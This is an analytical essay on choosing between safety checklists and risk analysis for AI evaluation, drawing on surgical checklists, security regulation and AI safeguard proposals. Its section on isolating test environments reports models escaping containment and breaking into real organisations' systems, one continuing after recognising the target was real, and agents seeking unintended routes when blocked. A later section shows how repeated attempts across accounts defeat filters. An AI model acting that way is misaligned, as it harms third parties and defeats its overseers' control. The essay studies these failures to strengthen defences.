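The last two recommendations concern scientists who need answers that other people could misuse. As models become more useful for research, developers would give vetted researchers special access. Developers that relaxed a model's restrictions for these users would have to add other forms of oversight. The acceptable refusal rate would therefore depend partly on the user.

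Such a standard would combine common measurements with requirements that depend on the model, its deployment and its users. Two companies could compare how their safeguards perform even if their models require different levels of protection. But the seven recommendations don't specify when a safeguard is good enough. GovAI acknowledges this and points out that current evaluations focus mostly on safeguards on the model itself, and less on access controls and monitoring after release.

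GovAI therefore also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results from all these protections and show which attackers they can adequately protect against. A deployment might be safe enough against a lone novice but not against a well-funded laboratory. These levels would be easy to compare, but strong monitoring could make it hard to see that a filter is weak, or the reverse. If developers also publish the separate results, outsiders can check which protection a level depends on most.

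## When a checklist is enough and when risk analysis is needed

Most of these laws and proposals are too new for anyone to know how well they work. Surgeons, payment card companies and the operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have used standard checklists for longer, and some of them also analyse the risks of each site. None of these fields is much like AI, but their experience helps show when a checklist is enough.

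### Two studies of one surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and who is in the room, and checks that it has taken precautions such as giving antibiotics on time. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the list in eight hospitals in places as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania, comparing patients treated before and after its introduction. Deaths fell by almost half, according to WHO's *Checklist helps reduce surgical complications, deaths*. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks.

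Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and within about two years every hospital had one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it at each of 101 hospitals, adjusting for differences such as age, illness and type of surgery.

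| Study | Patients | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11% and 7% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | about 215,700 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist may have had a modest benefit, but the data are hard to reconcile with a fall in deaths of nearly half. If the whole difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients treated after hospitals adopted the checklist.

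One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but no one independently confirmed this. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell sharply for patients with a completed checklist but did not fall for the others. The checklist may not have caused this difference, because teams may have skipped it in emergencies, when patients were more likely to die anyway.

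The original study may also have exaggerated the effect. Staff who know that researchers are watching may work more carefully, and surgery tends to become safer over time with or without a list. Ontario's patients also differed, since about 61% went home the same day and few of them were likely to die. That difference can't fully explain the result, because deaths among patients who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

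*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) is a debate on this question between researchers from the two studies. Urbach and Dimick thought it implausible that confirming names and precautions could prevent half of all deaths after surgery, since modern hospitals already required most of the steps. The only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, had found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. It had also left out patients in the checklist group whose teams didn't comply.

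Haynes and Gawande replied that Ontario had hurried. They pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported programme that included the checklist, with no such fall among patients who didn't have surgery. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with coaching and team training saw a 22% reduction, and the others saw none. Urbach and Dimick objected that hospitals which finish such a programme differ from those that don't, and their opponents largely conceded the point. (Gawande, who led the development of the checklist, also earns royalties from writing about checklists.)

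Both sides want surgeons to keep using the list, and Urbach and Dimick credit it with better teamwork. A reasonable reading is that a checklist can help a team that uses it to talk, but a mandate to report completed checklists doesn't make teams use them that way. Haynes and Gawande themselves say that England's early mandate produced very high rates of documentation but patchy use.

None of these studies compared a checklist with risk analysis. Surgeons examine each patient and plan each operation whether or not they have a list, so the WHO checklist supplemented individual judgement. The studies therefore can't show what happens when a list replaces that judgement, as it may when an evaluator who knows nothing about electricity approves a supplier's assistant.

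### Rules for reactors, chemical plants and card payments

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), RAND's review of American security regimes, offers a more direct comparison. Some regulators prescribe particular measures. Others set an outcome and let each organisation decide how to achieve it, or let the measures depend on the organisation's own risks.

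The payment card industry's standard mostly prescribes specific measures, including how to control network access and how to test the controls. It can do this because shops, banks and payment processors handle much the same data. A company may still use a different measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same objective.

Chemical plants differ much more. The US programme for securing them, whose legal authority lapsed in 2023, used fixed quantities of dangerous chemicals to decide which sites to cover, then set 18 outcomes for those sites to achieve, such as deterring theft. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores hazardous chemicals. Requiring a fence around the site would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling entry to the building would work better.

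American nuclear regulation applies fixed duties to every operator and uses risk analysis to decide where to inspect most closely. Every reactor operator needs a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke if the operator doesn't meet its requirements. Operators must also report performance indicators and events that could compromise security, and the commission focuses its inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. An AI regulator could likewise apply one checklist to all developers and send its few experts to the worrying cases. This approach depends on good indicators, because an operator whose reports look fine may get less scrutiny.

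Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which type of rule produces the best security, because organisations publish too little about how secure they are, but they found that self-assessment was unreliable under both types. The US Department of Defense let contractors attest that they met its list of cybersecurity requirements, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. The health department also found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards when it began to audit compliance with its more flexible rules on medical data.

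Flexible rules also caused problems. Smaller health care providers struggled to complete the required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. Regulators need expertise too, and the health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches increased. Flexible wording didn't keep the rules current either. Reviewers found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years.

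### Six conditions for relying on a checklist

A checklist is enough when a separate analysis of the system would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose there is a probability q that a system has a serious hazard the list misses, and a probability d that an analyst would find the hazard in time for someone to fix it. If the hazard would cause harm H and the analysis costs C, the analysis is worth adding when

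q × d × H > C.

Suppose the imaginary electricity supplier has a 5% chance of a missed hazard that would cost $200,000, and an analyst would find it half the time. The expected benefit of an analysis is $5,000 (0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000), so it is worthwhile at $3,000 but not at $20,000. Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, and money is a poor measure of a death, but the formula shows what to ask about and suggests six conditions that favour a checklist.

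For a checklist to be enough, the hazards should be known and stable, which keeps q low. Card payments come close to meeting this condition, because thieves want the same data from every shop. Hazardous chemicals on a campus don't meet it, because the danger depends on the site.

A checklist should also have a test that reliably detects each hazard, because listing a hazard doesn't protect anyone if the test misses it. The payment card industry requires automated scans for weaknesses, but Mitch and colleagues cite research in which some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

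An evaluation's result applies only if people use the configuration that the evaluators tested, or one whose changes couldn't affect the result. Patches already make this difficult for routers, and it is harder for AI models, which developers may update every few weeks.

For a checklist to be enough, people must not adapt to it in ways that leave the hazard in place. Ontario hospitals knew that the public would see how often they completed their checklists, and the completion rate rose to almost 100% while deaths barely changed. Adaptation is harmless if the test covers everything that matters, as the SSH test does for a router's encryption settings, but no fixed set of harmful requests can cover everything that matters for a model.

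A team can stop after a checklist only if a missed hazard would do limited harm. If a hazard has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring and would cost $10 billion, an analysis with only a 10% chance of finding it is worth up to $1 million. A checklist may still be useful when the harm is severe, as in surgery, where a mistake can kill the patient, but surgeons don't treat it as sufficient.

Finally, a checklist is attractive when evaluators of ordinary skill must compare many systems. The American rules on medical data cover more than a million organisations, and no regulator could find a skilled analyst for each of them. In the formula, inexperienced analysts lower d, and a shortage of good ones raises C. These constraints make risk analysis less attractive, but they don't make the checklist safer. If a missed hazard could kill thousands of people, a shortage of analysts is a better reason to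 delay a release than to rely on the checklist.

The surgical evidence suggests that these conditions are not enough. The hazards on the WHO checklist are familiar, the checks are simple, and a team makes them on the patient it is about to treat, yet mandating the checklist had little visible effect. Someone independent also has to confirm that people carry out the checks rather than only record them, and risk analysis needs the same confirmation.

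### When to add analysis and when to drop the list

Most failures of these conditions are reasons to add something to the list.

| What is wrong | What to do |
|---|---|
| The system has hazards that the list's writers didn't foresee | Analyse this system and write tests for what the analysis finds |
| The test doesn't track the hazard | Replace the test, or remove the item if no better test exists |
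| The product changes after the test | Decide in advance which changes require a new test, and monitor the product in use |
| Developers adapt to the test | Use fresh or secret questions, and let testers attack the system freely |
| A missed hazard could be catastrophic | Trace the paths to harm, build several protections, and have someone decide whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| There are too few skilled analysts | Keep the list for everyone and assign the analysts to the most dangerous systems |

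A bad test is the clearest reason to remove an item from a checklist. If a scanner misses the weaknesses it should find, running it wastes money and a pass gives the buyer false confidence. An evaluator who removes the test should still record the hazard, or the next reader may assume that it doesn't exist.

Dropping a whole list is harder to justify. It makes sense if nearly all the items are irrelevant to the product and nobody needs to compare results. It can also make sense if the list takes time and money that would do more good elsewhere, which is roughly why the US Common Criteria scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems. But without any common list, developers can again leave inconvenient hazards out of their analyses. The card industry's rule is a better model for most disputes, because it lets a company replace one unsuitable item if it can defend the substitute.

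Some checklist items usually still apply to an unusual product. A hospital that wants an AI system to monitor patients needs an analysis of what happens when the system misses an alarm, which a general checklist can't provide. But the hospital also needs to know who can log in and whether the system keeps records, and an evaluator can check both with a checklist.

### Isolating a test environment

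Evaluators test how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target inside an isolated environment, often with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off. If the isolation is flawed, the test can harm outsiders.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside evaluation company whose environment it was using, knew that a misconfiguration had left the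 connection open.

A simple check would probably have caught this. Before each evaluation, a small program inside the environment could try to reach several outside addresses, and the evaluators wouldn't start if it reached any of them. This kind of check suits the problem because the hazard is well known, the test measures it directly on the machines the model will use, and a network setting can't adapt to pass the test. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand, together with live monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The check has to cover every machine and every kind of connection, since trying one website from one computer could miss an open path elsewhere.

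Looking for the fault afterwards is much less efficient. Suppose a company reviews a random 1% of its transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. If six runs in the whole collection went wrong, the sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁶). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic discovered a fourth case from January only in August.

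The same check wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, because the environment would have appeared sealed before the run. It also wouldn't have helped the UK AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access for a test, during which the model took unauthorised actions. The hazard in that test was how the model would use access it was supposed to have.

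Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a list of practices. They should verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and monitor each run so that they can stop it. They should also make sure that the model can complete its task, and tell it what it may not do, with wording such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

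The last two items are less obvious than the connection test, and both reflect what went wrong. In two of the three July incidents, the model couldn't reach its practice target and went looking for another. Because the instructions had ruled out internet access, the models tended to assume that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. Someone who wrote a list in June might well have included the connection test and missed the wording of the prompt. The new list turns a risk analysis into fixed requirements, much like a Protection Profile, but Anthropic wrote it within about a month of finding the fault.

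Evaluators should go beyond an ordinary checklist by having the model itself try to break out of containment, under close supervision and without internet access. Two teams might do this with very different skill, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible, but the exercise is one of the few ways to look for unknown flaws.

Isolation therefore needs a checklist first, then risk analysis for models that might defeat it. Another question is how a model behaves if the isolation fails. In all four runs of one incident, an older model recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it described them as both. A properly sealed environment would have protected the three organisations, but it might have left the older model's behaviour undiscovered.

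### Judging safeguards against biological misuse

Safeguards against biological misuse do not meet several of the conditions for relying on a checklist. Attackers adapt, a single success could be catastrophic, and the same model may have different filters for the public and for vetted scientists. The common measurements that GovAI's proposed standard would provide are still valuable, because buyers and governments need to compare developers. But it is difficult to judge safety from those measurements.

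Suppose a developer has one filter on requests and another on answers, and each misses 1% of dangerous exchanges in a standard test. If the filters fail independently, only one dangerous exchange in 10,000 gets past both. But if the same disguise works on both, the figure could be as high as one in 100. An evaluator who tests each filter separately gets the same two scores in either case. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator has to look for weaknesses the filters share and test them together against people trying to defeat both.

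An attacker can also try again. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, and the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts. Someone with one account has about an 18% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.99²⁰), while someone with ten accounts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The most useful test may therefore be whether a person can easily open ten accounts. A checklist for filters wouldn't include that test, but an analyst who traced the attacker's path from the beginning probably would.

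A checklist is still useful for finding safeguards that are plainly inadequate. A filter that misses 30% of known dangerous requests needs work, whatever else the developer has built. But a good score can't show that the safeguards are adequate. Before release, the developer should also have to explain which attackers it expects to stop, what an attacker would gain by succeeding once, and how quickly its staff would notice. An outsider should then try to prove the explanation wrong.

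A risk analysis can still end without a clear answer. Nobody can measure how often people attempt to make a biological weapon with a particular model, and estimates of the damage vary enormously. But the analysis may show which assumption the decision depends on. For example, if the safeguards are adequate only while attackers can't open many accounts, the developer knows what to monitor and when to withdraw the model.

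### Releasing an agent that works unattended for days

Suppose the electricity supplier wants an agent to correct wrong bills over a weekend, with nobody watching. The agent will take about 5,000 actions in 72 hours. If each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious mistake, the chance of at least one by Monday is about 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

A short test is unlikely to reveal this. In one hour the agent takes about 70 actions, so the chance of seeing a mistake is 0.7%. Even 100 such tests without a mistake would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 2,300 actions, a rate that could still mean two serious mistakes in a weekend. The calculation also holds only if the agent is as reliable on Sunday as in its first hour. By then it may be working from its own earlier notes, including any errors in them, and tests that always start afresh don't cover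 that situation.

No standard test exists for such long tasks, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A checklist can still cover the software around the agent. An evaluator can confirm that the agent can't delete records, the system logs every action, staff can stop the agent at any time, and no refund exceeds $100.

But the agent could stay within all these limits and still cause a large loss. If it misreads a tariff and wrongly refunds $100 to each of 5,000 customers, the supplier loses $500,000. Someone who considers in advance what could go wrong over the weekend might add a limit on total refunds, or have the agent pause after the first 50 so that a person can check them.

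The analyst should also ask what the agent will do when it gets stuck. Anthropic warns that agents often look for another way to complete a task when the intended one isn't available, as happened in the July incidents. If the billing database fails on Saturday night, the agent may wait, or it may look for the same data in a system it was never meant to use. The supplier can find out which it does by switching off the database during a trial.

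Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other fields what would do most for AI security. Frameworks for what agents are permitted to do ranked third in importance. A framework for managing the risks of agents ranked tenth in importance but fourth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are expert opinion and don't show that either framework works. The paper also discloses that some of its authors could profit from the recommendations, including staff of Irregular, which sells evaluations and audits, and a co-founder of a company that makes monitoring tools for agents.

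An agent that works for days therefore needs its own risk analysis, which should at least include a list of permissions. The supplier can reduce the amount of analysis needed by making mistakes reversible. If the agent only prepares the corrections over the weekend and an employee approves them on Monday, a wrong tariff takes the employee some time to fix instead of causing a $500,000 loss. This safeguard fails if the employee approves 5,000 corrections in an hour, because that is too fast to check them.

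### Who decides whether the conditions hold

A serious objection to any rule for choosing between a checklist and risk analysis is that applying it seems to require the judgement that checklists were meant to replace. People adopt checklists partly because they don't trust the judgement of the person doing the work, who may be inexperienced, hurried or keen to sell the product. Yet to apply the rule, somebody has to judge whether the hazards are known, whether the test tracks them and how much harm a missed hazard could do.

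The July incidents show how easily that judgement can be wrong. Before the evaluations, Anthropic and Irregular would presumably have said the environment was isolated, since neither knew otherwise. A developer with a release date to meet also has a reason to decide that its product is ordinary and the common list is enough, much as the people responsible for the Nimrod assumed it was safe.

Outside reviewers could choose between a checklist and risk analysis, and set a date for revising any checklist. They could decide once for a whole category of product, so that a few experienced people make the judgement and hundreds of evaluators apply it. The reviewers would publish their reasons, and a developer that disagreed would have to argue its case in public. The choice would still require judgement, but it would no longer be made by the people with the most to gain from a short evaluation.

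Outside reviewers have weaknesses too. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP took so long to approve cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones. Reviewers who sell risk analysis may recommend too much of it, just as laboratories paid by manufacturers may test too little. Reviewers also need access. After the July incidents caused harm, Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Most evaluators get far less access before a release.

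When reviewers can't agree whether a condition holds, they can compare the consequences of running an unnecessary analysis with those of skipping a necessary one. For the billing agent, the first mistake might waste $20,000 and two weeks, while the second might cost $500,000. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the difference is so large that the developer should have to show why the checklist is enough. For a spam filter, anyone who wants further analysis should have to explain what it might find.

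A fixed revision date is useful mainly because someone then has to review the list even if nobody has complained about it. For AI, that date will often come too late, since a list due for review in two years could miss several generations of models. Reviewers should therefore also name events that reopen the list early, such as an incident it failed to prevent, a new kind of access for the model, or a test that nearly every product passes. Reviewers can learn of such incidents only if companies tell them what went wrong. Two of the three organisations in the July incidents hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.
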